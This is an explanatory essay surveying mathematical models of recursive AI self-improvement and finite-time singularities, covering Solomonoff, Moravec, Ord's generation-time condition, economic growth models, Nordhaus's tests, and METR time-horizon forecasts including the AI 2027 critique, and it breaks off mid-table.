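The idea began without equations. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that an "explosion" would clearly occur once a machine was good enough to design an even better one. Good (1965) gave the better-known version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, which would leave human intelligence far behind. Most of the article is about the human brain, which Good thought people needed to understand better before they could build the first such machine. He declined to guess how the later ones would work.

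Good's argument gives a sequence of ever better machines but leaves open how much better each one is and how long it takes to build. If a machine that scores 100 builds one that scores 110, and each later gain is half the previous one, every machine beats its predecessor but none reaches 120. Each machine might also take longer to build than the last. In a November 1996 exchange on the Extropians list, Hanson suggested that the task could get harder so fast that smarter beings take longer to improve on themselves.

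Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which faster processors lead to faster designers, who then build even faster processors. Either could happen without the other. The speed explosion is easier to model because computing speed has a unit of measurement and a long historical record.

### Solomonoff's two equations

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every four years, thanks to the work of computer scientists. If machines did as much of this work as the human scientists, he reasoned, the doubling would take two years. His equations are

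dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

where c is the size of the research community, human and artificial, and x is computing power per dollar. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers, and R = 1 means that one year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. A is (ln 2)/4, so x would double every four years if c stayed at 1. Combining the two equations gives

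dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the squared term dominates and growth is hyperbolic with an exponent of 2. Solomonoff calculated that c becomes infinite after 4.62 years if R = 1, 11.11 years if R = 0.1 and 21.51 years if R = 0.01. Cutting the budget by a factor of a hundred delays the singularity by only about 17 years. Exact integration gives dates about a tenth of a year earlier than Solomonoff's.

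Solomonoff estimated roughly that ten thousand machines, each with the computing power of a human brain, would cost about $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would bring the "infinity point" after about 11 years, in 2036. He did not expect an actual infinity, writing that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down. He predicted only that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold.

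Even a hundredfold rise requires the equations to hold until shortly before the community's size becomes infinite. With R = 0.1, the community has only doubled after five and a half years, is about 12 times its original size after ten, and passes 100 times that size about six weeks before it becomes infinite. Solomonoff thought the weakest assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper. Past progress had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. He saw enough new ones coming for several more factors of ten, but beyond that he had only "a faith based on performance of the past".

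### How the exponential becomes a hyperbola

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, published a simpler version in 1996, which Chalmers quotes. In it, the researchers are computers, and computing speed doubles after every two years of their work. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. Together the doublings take 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years. Ord credits this model to Solomonoff, although in Solomonoff's model the researchers mainly grow in number and the doubling time starts at four years.

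In this model the original trend never changes. Let S be computing speed and w the amount of research done so far, in years of work at human speed. The trend is

dS/dw = kS, with k = (ln 2)/2

As long as humans do the research, each calendar year contains one year of work, and S grows exponentially over time. If the researchers run at speed S, each calendar year contains S years of work, so dw/dt = S and

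dS/dt = kS²

The speed is still an exponential function of the work done, but it is now a hyperbolic function of the date, and it becomes infinite after 1/k, or 2.9 years. Yudkowsky's version takes four years because the researchers wait until each doubling is complete, whereas in the equation they benefit from every small improvement immediately. On a clock that ran at the researchers' speed, the speed would double every two years forever, and the clock would never reach the singular date.

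The four-line argument from exponential progress to a singularity therefore works if we add the premise that the pace of research rises in proportion to computing speed. This premise is much harder to defend than the exponential trend. When Yudkowsky put the argument to the Extropians list, Hanson replied that computer power does not equal smartness. Research may also need experiments and new factories, which faster processors speed up much less.

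We cannot infer from the existing trend whether the premise is true. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, describes a model in which AI improves exponentially until it matches its human engineers and then takes over from them. With a doubling time of 18 months, the singularity comes 2.16 years after the takeover. But Kendiukhov points out that many rules could relate an engineer's intelligence to the rate of progress. Human engineers' intelligence stays constant, so every such rule gives the same exponential before the takeover, and the curves differ only afterward. AI reaches a singularity if its growth rate is proportional to the engineer's intelligence, whereas it grows as a double exponential and stays finite if the rate is proportional to the logarithm of that intelligence.

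### Moravec's equations

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge, W, multiplies computing speed, V, by a fixed factor. For example, a new algorithm might halve the calculations a task needs, and a new chip design might double the calculations per second. With suitable units, this gives V = e^W. He then considered three cases.

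If humans do all the research at a steady pace, then dW/dt = 1 and V = e^t, which is an ordinary Moore's law. If computers do all of it, then dW/dt = V and V = −1/t, which starts at negative t and becomes infinite at t = 0. The case he thought most realistic combines the two:

dW/dt = 1 + V

V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1)

Here V also measures how much computers contribute to research compared with humans. The table applies this formula to a Moore's law with a two-year doubling time.

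| Years before the singular date | V if only humans do research | V if humans and computers do research |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.00098 | 0.00098 |
| 10 | 0.031 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 2.4 |
| 1 month | 0.97 | 34 |

Ten years before the singularity, the model's curve differs from Moore's law by only 3%. Computers begin to contribute as much as humans only two years before the singularity, and this interval always equals one doubling time of the original trend. Someone who waited for a clear departure from Moore's law would have very little warning.

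Moravec called the assumption V = e^W "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. He tried weaker assumptions and found that most still led to a singularity. Even if V is only the square of W, the solution is W = tan t, which becomes infinite at t = π/2. The singularity disappeared only when he made V proportional to W. Finney objected later in 1999 that knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to computing power, because of diminishing returns and the difficulty of coordinating ever more computers and people.

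In 2003, Moravec discussed the mathematics with Kurzweil and Vinge. His *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) reduces the model to a single equation for one quantity, x. He had been surprised to find that dx/dt = x² has a singularity, and he now worked out that dx/dt = xⁿ has one for any exponent n above 1.

He then looked for growth faster than exponential but slower than hyperbolic. One candidate was dx/dt = x(1 + ln x), Kurzweil's preferred equation, which gives a double exponential and stays finite. Squaring the factor (1 + ln x) produces a singularity at t = 1. Multiplying the right-hand side by 1 + ln(1 + ln x) instead gives a triple exponential, which is also finite, and each further nested logarithmic factor adds another exponential without producing a singularity.

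In a passage Sandberg quotes from the exchange, Kurzweil gave his network argument for the logarithm and said that an exponent above 1 was hard to justify on theoretical grounds. If growth starts at 7% a year, squaring the bracketed term cuts the time to reach 1,000 from 29.5 years to 12.5 and makes x infinite after 14.3. Nobody measures knowledge precisely enough to tell a logarithm from its square, so the participants could not have settled the question with data. Ord makes the same complaint about AI, arguing that models of this kind are extremely sensitive near the border between finite and infinite growth and that measurements of intelligence are rough.

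### Ord's condition on generation time

All of Moravec's equations treat improvement as continuous, so that every advance immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, an AI system has to design, build or train its successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time". It could be decades for a new method of making chips, months for a better way of training a model, or seconds for a change to the software around a model.

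**A fixed generation time rules out a singularity.** Like a population that changes in steps, capability is finite after every round. If each round takes a week, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date. Larger gains per round do not change this. Suppose the first round doubles a machine's capability, the second doubles it twice, the third four times, and so on. After ten weeks capability has risen by a factor of about 10³⁰⁸, which is enormous but finite. The same reasoning applies if the generation time varies but never falls below some minimum.

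**Generation times must have a finite sum to produce a singularity.** As with doubling times, it is not enough for them to approach zero. The terms of both 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... approach zero, but only the first series has a finite sum. Ord calls this requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.

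**The gains must add up to infinity.** Infinitely many rounds are not enough if capability approaches a ceiling, as with the machines that never score 120. But small gains can be enough, such as 1 in every round, or 1 in the first round, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

A singularity occurs if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains in capability add up to an infinite one. Capability then passes every level before a definite date.

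Whether growth has a finite-time singularity is a poor test of whether it is fast enough to matter. Ord illustrates this with two processes whose generation times are almost the same. In the first, generation n takes 1/n years and multiplies capability A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A passes 10⁶⁰⁰ within 25 months, yet the process has no singularity. In the second, generation n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This process reaches a singularity after about 100.6 years, but A is only about 1,050 the day before.

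The result also shows that a singularity doesn't require exponential progress. According to Ord, Moravec had noticed that computing speed only needs to grow with the square of the number of generations. If the first generation takes two years and generation n runs n² times as fast as the first, the generations take 2 years, 1/2 year, 2/9 year and so on, and infinitely many fit into 3.3 years. If generation n is only n times as fast, there is no singularity.

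### What continuous models leave out

A continuous equation such as dS/dt = kS² does not show whether growth speeds up because each round of design brings a larger gain or because each round takes less time. This is the most important assumption, because only shorter rounds can produce a singularity. Adding a fixed delay to the equation, so that growth today depends on capability a week ago, removes the singularity.

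Continuous equations still work well while the generation time is short compared with the doubling time, just as a bank's daily compounding is almost the same as continuous compounding. Suppose a new generation takes at least a week, and speed starts out growing at a rate that would double it every two years. Then dS/dt = kS² is a reasonable guide until speed has risen about 75-fold, two weeks before the singular date. After that the equation requires speed to double in less than a week, which is faster than new machines can arrive.

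Ord's result undermines the inference from accelerating growth to a singularity. If some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, many economic models would represent the acceleration as hyperbolic. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date. Whether a singularity will occur depends on the whole future course of the feedback, so a finite record can't establish the answer without strong assumptions about the form of the curve. Ord recommends that AI companies measure their generation times and suggests that governments might require them to report the figures.

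### A floor of one week

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. The fastest feedback loops, such as a model rewriting the software around itself, change only a small part of what makes a better AI researcher, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon. The slower loops involve training runs or chip factories, and each loop probably has a minimum duration.

Suppose we add a minimum doubling time of one week to Yudkowsky's version, in which the doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on. The seventh doubling takes about 11 days and ends just under four years after the start, when speed has risen 128-fold. Without the minimum, the eighth would take less than six days, but now it and every later doubling take a week. From then on growth is exponential again, with a doubling time of one week instead of two years. By year 5, speed has doubled about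 60 times, a factor of about 10¹⁸.

| Shortest possible doubling | Rise in speed by year 4 | Rise in speed by year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 | 16 |
| 1 month | 64 | 260,000 |
| 1 week | 256 | 10¹⁸ |
| 1 day | 2,048 | 10¹¹³ |
| none | infinite | undefined |

In every row but the last, nothing special happens at year 4. Growth after that depends almost entirely on the minimum, which had no effect during the first two years. A forecaster who had fitted the early doublings perfectly would still not know whether to expect a 16-fold or a 10¹⁸-fold rise by year 5.

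The larger figures also assume that speed can keep doubling forever. Ord expects a ceiling, which might come from the limits of things such as silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. Growth could therefore stop far below the highest physically possible level of intelligence, and two intelligence explosions could end at different levels.

Putting the minimum and the ceiling together, Ord describes a path that he finds plausible:

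- Human researchers improve AI at a steady exponential rate.
- AI takes over more of the research and the generation time falls, so growth becomes super-exponential.
- The generation time reaches its minimum, and growth settles into a much faster exponential.
- Capability approaches its ceiling and levels off, as on a logistic curve.

A hyperbola might fit the super-exponential phase well, but it would no longer fit once the generation time stopped falling, perhaps long before capability neared any ceiling. The path also depends on each round improving AI by a constant factor. If later improvements are harder to find, the third phase would be slower than exponential.

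Ord warns that none of this makes self-improving AI safe. If automation only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, a quantity that doubled every two years would double about every ten weeks. He expects such a speed-up to help AI capabilities more than safety research or society's ability to respond. Each new model would be a larger step beyond the last, so people would have less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems before much more powerful ones arrived. A company a few months ahead of its rivals would also have a much larger lead in capability, making it more likely that one developer becomes dominant.

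## Economic growth models that reach infinite output

Growth economists ask whether self-improving technology could make the output of the whole economy infinite, as well as the speed of computers. In Moravec's equations, each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing speed. Most economists start from the less favourable assumption that each discovery makes the next one harder to find.

### Jones's equation with human and artificial researchers

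The economist Charles Jones introduced the standard equation in 1995. In Ord's notation it is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort. Twice as many researchers working at the same time produce less than twice as much if some of them chase the same ideas. The exponent β is above zero and measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

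If the number of researchers, L, stays constant, this is a power law with an exponent below 1, so technology, A, grows more slowly than an exponential. Jones attributed steady progress to growth in the number of researchers. If L grows by 1% a year, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β per cent a year, and that rate falls towards zero if L stops growing.

AI changes this because better technology then also supplies more researchers. Suppose AI systems do research as well as people, and let A be the efficiency of the software, meaning the amount of research work it gets out of each unit of computing power. With C units of computing power, the artificial workforce is L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

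dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, growth is hyperbolic when λ is greater than β, exponential when they are equal, and slower than exponential when λ is smaller. The table shows one case where λ is greater than β and one where it is smaller, with A starting at 1 and growing at 7% a year.

| | λ = 0.75, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent of A | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Effect of doubling A on the growth rate | up 19% | down 16% |
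| A in year 40 | 123 | 8.4 |
| Growth rate in year 40 | 23% | 4.1% |
| Year in which A reaches 1,000 | 47 | 264 |
| Year in which A becomes infinite | 57 | never |

In the first case, doubling A doubles the workforce, and the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems. In the second case they don't, although after five years the two values of A still differ by only 3%.

The loop resembles Kremer's model of population, with software in place of people. Ord points out that the number of researchers grows but their ability stays the same, so the loop models a labour explosion and not an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. But the equation is continuous, so it ignores generation time.

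### Type I and Type II explosions

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Aghion, Jones and Jones classify Kurzweil's prediction for 2045 as Type I, which fits his statement that growth rates remain finite. They read Vinge as predicting Type II, although he had written in 1998 that he never meant that anything would become infinite.

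Trammell and Korinek note in *Economic growth under transformative AI* that AI could also have milder effects in standard models, either reducing the growth rate or raising it permanently to a new constant level. The Industrial Revolution had the second effect, raising world growth from near zero to more than 2% a year.

A Type I explosion follows if machines do every task in producing goods while technology keeps improving. Output is then AK, where A is the level of technology and K is the stock of machines. If people reinvest a share s of output and machines don't wear out, the stock grows at the rate sA. Output therefore grows at g + sA, where g is the growth rate of technology. If g is 2% and sA starts at 5%, output grows by 7% a year at first, 39% a year after a century and 275% a year after two centuries, but output remains finite throughout.

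To model a Type II explosion, Aghion and colleagues assume that machines do all the research while people still make the goods. The rate of discovery is then KA^(1−β). Discoveries raise output, savings from the extra output pay for more machines, and the machines make more discoveries. Output becomes infinite at a finite date if β is below 1.

Machines may not even need to do all the work. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, the scarcest input ends up limiting output, so people hold growth back for as long as any task requires them. If it equals 1, partial automation can be enough. Suppose machines do half the tasks in production and half in research, and the rate of discovery rises with the square root of existing knowledge. A Type II explosion then occurs if doubling the level of technology raises output by more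 than 41%, with the same people and machines. (Jones has since marked a mistake in the published proof of this result and credits Philip Trammell with finding it and supplying a correct one.)

Aghion and colleagues also show that AI can raise growth without an explosion. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year, a fixed number of human researchers concentrate on an exponentially shrinking set of tasks. Technology can then grow exponentially without more researchers.

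### Obstacles to an explosion

The first obstacle Aghion and colleagues list is that AI may never learn to do some essential task. In that case, growth could still be faster than today, but explosions that depend on replacing people entirely would be impossible.

Research might also become too difficult even for machines. The second model has no explosion if β is above 1. Research gets harder for people partly because they have to learn more before they can contribute anything new, and an AI system that can absorb far more knowledge might escape this problem. But if there are fewer good ideas left to find, machines face the same shortage. Aghion and colleagues compare this to fishing, where AI may help the fishermen but "it would not change what is in the pond".

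Physical limits on a few essential tasks could have a similar effect. The fastest computers became about 10¹¹ times faster between the Second World War and 2016, while power plants improved only modestly, and thermodynamics limits how much better they can get. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half and AI makes 90% of them infinitely productive. If the other 10% do not improve, output rises only tenfold, or a hundredfold if all workers move to the unimproved tasks. This rules out a Type II explosion. Growth could still accelerate if machines could do the remaining tasks cheaply and keep getting somewhat better at them.

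In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones calls such tasks "weak links". He observes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. He still thinks it distinctly possible that AI will speed up growth, which has been stable at roughly 2% a year in the United States for 150 years.

The last obstacle is a weakening incentive to innovate. An innovator earns profits until a better product arrives. If machines do the first stage of each innovation and people have to complete it, faster machines shorten the period in which anyone can profit from the human work. As the time between innovations approaches zero, so does the return on human research, and growth tapers off. This obstacle would disappear if machines could do both stages.

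### The rule against infinite knowledge

Some growth theorists assume that a Type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite in finite time, cannot happen. Sandberg quotes theorists who follow the economist Robert Solow in holding that knowledge cannot become infinite in finite time. They had already amended an earlier model to prevent faster-than-exponential growth. They also rule out knowledge that starts from zero at a finite past date, and the two assumptions together leave only exponential growth.

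Sandberg answers that a model need not hold forever. The rule about the past rejects the second case in the table above because that curve, traced backwards, reaches zero 57 years before the start. But someone who fits the curve to recent decades is not claiming that technology began at that point.

The rule against infinite knowledge makes sense in a theory meant to hold for all future time, but it gives no reason to expect growth to stay exponential over the next few decades. A theorist who allows only exponential growth also assumes that doubling the stock of knowledge exactly doubles the rate of discovery, which is an empirical question.

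Kendiukhov suggests that economists neglected explosive models partly because they saw little evidence for them, and partly because the models depend on research not having diminishing returns. These are better objections than the prediction of infinite output itself, because they also apply to the years before output is supposed to become infinite.

### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of explosive growth in American economic data. His model has two inputs, labour and steadily improving "information capital" such as computers and software. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is above 1, producers rely more and more on information capital, its share of income approaches 100%, and growth accelerates.

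In one simulation, labour is constant, capital improves by 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth becomes enormous after about 70 years. *Failed Singularity Model*, a commentary on the paper, notes that this happens although the rate of innovation never changes. Wages also grow ever faster, even as workers' share of income shrinks towards zero.

This is a Type I explosion, with finite output at every date. In a draft of the paper, Nordhaus defines the singularity as the date when economic growth passes 20% a year. The table gives the results from that draft, which uses data up to about 2015.

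| Sign of an approaching singularity | Finding | Time to singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 | ambiguous: close to 1 | |
| Rising productivity growth | no: it peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | |
| Rising share of income going to capital | yes: up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | about 100 years |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | no: the ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | |
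| Information capital a rising share of all capital | yes, though the share of computers themselves has recently fallen | over 100 years |
| Productivity accelerating in industries that use information technology | no | |

The last test checks whether statisticians have missed large improvements in computers and software. Any missed improvements should appear as unexplained productivity gains in the industries that use this technology, but Nordhaus found no broad gains of that kind. In total, two of the six tests pass, three fail and one is ambiguous. *Failed Singularity Model* reports that the published estimates reject four of the six.

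In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. If capital's share of American income kept rising at its recent slow pace, it would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. This date could be too late, because in the model a larger capital share speeds up investment, which raises the share further.

Nordhaus also tested whether consumers were shifting their spending towards the goods whose prices fell fastest. Over the whole economy, they were shifting it slightly away from those goods, which reduced growth by about 0.1% a year.

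The results are good evidence that computers had not set off an economic explosion by 2015. They are weaker evidence about a feedback loop in AI research, because such a loop could strengthen for years while the industry was too small to affect national productivity or capital's share of income.

### Loops that reinforce one another

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend Jones's equation to a network of research fields in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. For example, better software can help engineers design better chips, and better chips run more software. The economy adds another loop, because higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes faster than exponential if the loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, even if no single loop is strong enough.

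In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other fields, and a singularity follows within six years. The singularity still happens if there are tasks that AI can't yet do, provided that AI takes them over fast enough. This is compatible with the argument about weak links because that argument assumes that some tasks never improve. The six-year result depends on AI doing all software research.

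Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a roughly 50% chance that a feedback loop in software alone could sustain accelerating progress after AI has taken over AI research. Its estimates are about 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

### Whether present feedback is strong enough

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration. If it does, better AI would raise the growth rate of AI capabilities even if the number of human researchers and computing power stayed the same.

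Their condition uses elasticities, which here measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. More efficient algorithms affect the rate of further improvement in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI systems more capable, which helps with research. Acceleration sustains itself if

(direct effect) + (effect of efficiency on capability) × (effect of capability on research) > 1

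Suppose the direct effect is 0.5 and the other two are 0.8 and 0.5. Their product is 0.4, so the total is 0.9 and growth slows down. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and the last figure rises to 0.7, the total is 1.06 and growth speeds up. In Jones's equation with artificial researchers, the direct effect is 1 − β and the product is λ, so the total is again above 1 only if λ exceeds β.

The direct effect is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so the second route has to make up the difference. Cunningham and colleagues estimate its strength with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. They calculate that each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual figure at around 9% since coding agents came into use, based on reports of how much AI tools speed up engineers.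 Over ten points, 9% compounds to a 2.4-fold gain in research productivity, short of the fourfold gain needed.

They conclude that feedback is probably still below the threshold, but that it has been getting stronger and could pass it soon. In a research note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose". They list several bottlenecks that could end an acceleration early, such as shortages of data or computing power for experiments, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

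*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a similar threshold, modelled on the reproduction number of an epidemic. This number measures the strength of the feedback relative to the rate at which research becomes harder. When it is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles. AI research could pass this threshold before any acceleration is visible. Rapid progress can also occur below it, for instance when companies buy more computers.

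Passing either threshold would not show that a finite-time singularity is coming. The double exponential dA/dt = A ln A has a total elasticity of 1 + 1/ln A, which is above 1 whenever A is above 1, yet A is finite at every date. A becomes infinite in finite time only if the elasticity stays far enough above 1 as A rises, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the elasticity to change as bottlenecks appear. They ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

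## AI capability trends in 2025 and 2026

If AI has begun to speed up AI research, measurements of AI capabilities should eventually show it. The two best-known measures, METR's time horizon and Epoch's Capabilities Index, track mostly the same models, but the first rises exponentially and the second rises in nearly a straight line. A well-known forecast from 2025 gave substantial weight to a version of METR's trend that reaches infinity within a few years.

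### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes in 50% of attempts. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes, not how long the AI takes.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the calculation. Software engineers attempt each task, typically about four times in all, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks it has no valid measurement and uses an expert's figure. Each AI then attempts the tasks repeatedly, and a program marks the results. In METR's original method, the logarithm of the odds of success falls by a fixed amount each time the task length doubles:

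ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. METR estimates a and b for each AI. The left side is zero when p = 1/2, so the horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes. For example, the horizon is 256 minutes if a = 4 and b = 0.5.

This fit doesn't use release dates, so the method doesn't force the horizons to grow exponentially. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives horizons of 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The doubling time depends on which models one includes. The last column of the table extends each trend from Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

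| Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon reaches a working month (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | July 2028 |
| since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | September 2027 |
| since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 |

The shorter doubling times for recent models could mean that growth is super-exponential, or that one exponential has given way to a faster one. The doubling times also depend on which tasks METR uses. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, its time horizon estimate fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The data are weakest for long tasks, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes.

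Ord notes that the longest tasks take humans 16 hours and that METR says this version can't be used to estimate longer horizons. METR added the last point to that chart, for Claude Mythos, in May 2026. In November it published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

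### Doublings that each take 10% less time

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), written to support the scenario, estimates when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task its best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. One of its methods extends METR's trend until the time horizon is long enough for such a system. Lifland gave a 45% probability, and Jurkovic 40%, that the trend would be super-exponential, with each doubling of the horizon taking 10% less time than the one before.

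Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first n doublings then take 40(1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, which is always less than 40, so infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. At a constant pace of four months per doubling, the same period would contain ten doublings, a rise of about a thousandfold.

| Month | Rise at a constant four months per doubling | Rise if each doubling takes 10% less time |
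|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 10 |
| 24 | 64 | 415 |
| 36 | 512 | 3.8 million |
| 39 | 861 | 35 billion |
| 40 | 1,024 | infinite |

As a formula, the faster curve is

H(t) = H₀/(1 − t/40)^6.58

where H₀ is the starting horizon and t is in months. This is hyperbolic growth, with an exponent of about 1.15 in the power-law family. After a year it is barely distinguishable from the exponential.

The forecast uses the super-exponential curve only until the time horizon reaches a chosen level, so it doesn't depend on the curve reaching infinity. Lifland and Jurkovic started from a horizon of 15 minutes, the length of task that the best model completed 80% of the time, and a first doubling of 4.5 months. Jurkovic set the required level at 1.5 months of work and Lifland at ten years. The super-exponential curve reaches these levels after 29 and 37 months, and the exponential curve reaches them after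 45 and 73. The 80-fold difference between their thresholds therefore shifts the result by 8 months on the super-exponential curve, compared with 28 on the exponential. These figures leave out the extra speed-up that the forecast assumes from AI helping with research.

### titotal's critique and the authors' reply

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, found that the model's formula gives a horizon of "-2542 − 11372i", a complex number, for 2030. The version above fails in the same way after month 40 because, like the doomsday equation after its singular date, it raises a negative number to a fractional power. Under the original rule, every doubling ends before month 40, so there is no horizon for any later date. titotal grants that the curve could still be a short-term approximation, but asks for evidence that this particular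 curve is the right one.

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the time horizon becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling time, whatever the starting horizon. titotal points out that one could start with a horizon of a nanosecond, require a horizon of a trillion years for superhuman coders, and still get them before the end of 2029.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that the doubling time depends on how capable the AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. This adjustment works. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. If each took longer than the next by the same rule, the first would take about 16 years and the horizon would become infinite after 163 years.

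The date is still as sensitive to the 10% figure after the reply, and the original forecast treated that figure as certain. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon reaches infinity after 45 months when each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, after 30 months when it takes 15% less, and after 90 months when it takes 5% less. METR's data can't determine the figure. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to the 11 available data points and found a negligible difference in fit, but one curve reaches infinity before 2030 while the other gives a horizon of a few months in that year. AI Futures Project agreed with this part of the critique and said that its case for super-exponential growth rested mainly on conceptual arguments.

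METR's 2025 paper argues that an AI that could do every task human experts can, with a success rate of at least 80%, would by definition have an infinite 80% horizon. If anyone ever builds such a system, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Another argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that long tasks draw on the same general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from a horizon of 1,000 years to 2,000 should take less progress than going from one minute to two. titotal doubts this, because AI systems learn from examples and there are far more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones.

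The argument from infinity is valid, but it doesn't establish a date or a rate. AI Futures Project considers it conceivable but unlikely that growth will stay exponential until just before such a system arrives. Its newer version of the curve measures progress not in months but in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Each doubling needs less additional progress than the last, so the date of the infinity depends on how fast computing and algorithms improve.

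titotal also found a programming error in how the forecast modelled AI's help with research, which had made the median date about nine months too early. Together with other corrections, fixing it moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. A replacement, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put the median for full automation of coding roughly three to five years later than the April forecast had.

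### What an infinite horizon would mean

Ord argues that some measures of AI could go to infinity without anything impossible happening. His example is the mean time between failures, which engineers use for machines. Suppose an AI gets 10% of its tasks wrong and cuts that figure by one percentage point a month. It averages 10 tasks per failure at the start, 20 in month 5 and 100 in month 9. This number follows a hyperbola that reaches infinity in month 10, while the share of tasks the AI gets right rises steadily from 90% to 100%. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, like the one at a black hole's horizon.

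He thinks METR's horizon is somewhat like this. An AI with an infinite horizon would do the kinds of tasks in the benchmark with perfect reliability, whatever their length. But it might still be unable to learn on the job or have original ideas, and another AI might solve much harder problems with less computing power.

Under METR's definition, an AI has an infinite 50% horizon if its success rate stays above one half at every task length, even if it sometimes fails. The table uses METR's equation with a = 4, so the AI completes 98% of one-minute tasks in every case. Only b changes, which measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

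| b | Success on 256-minute tasks | 50% time horizon |
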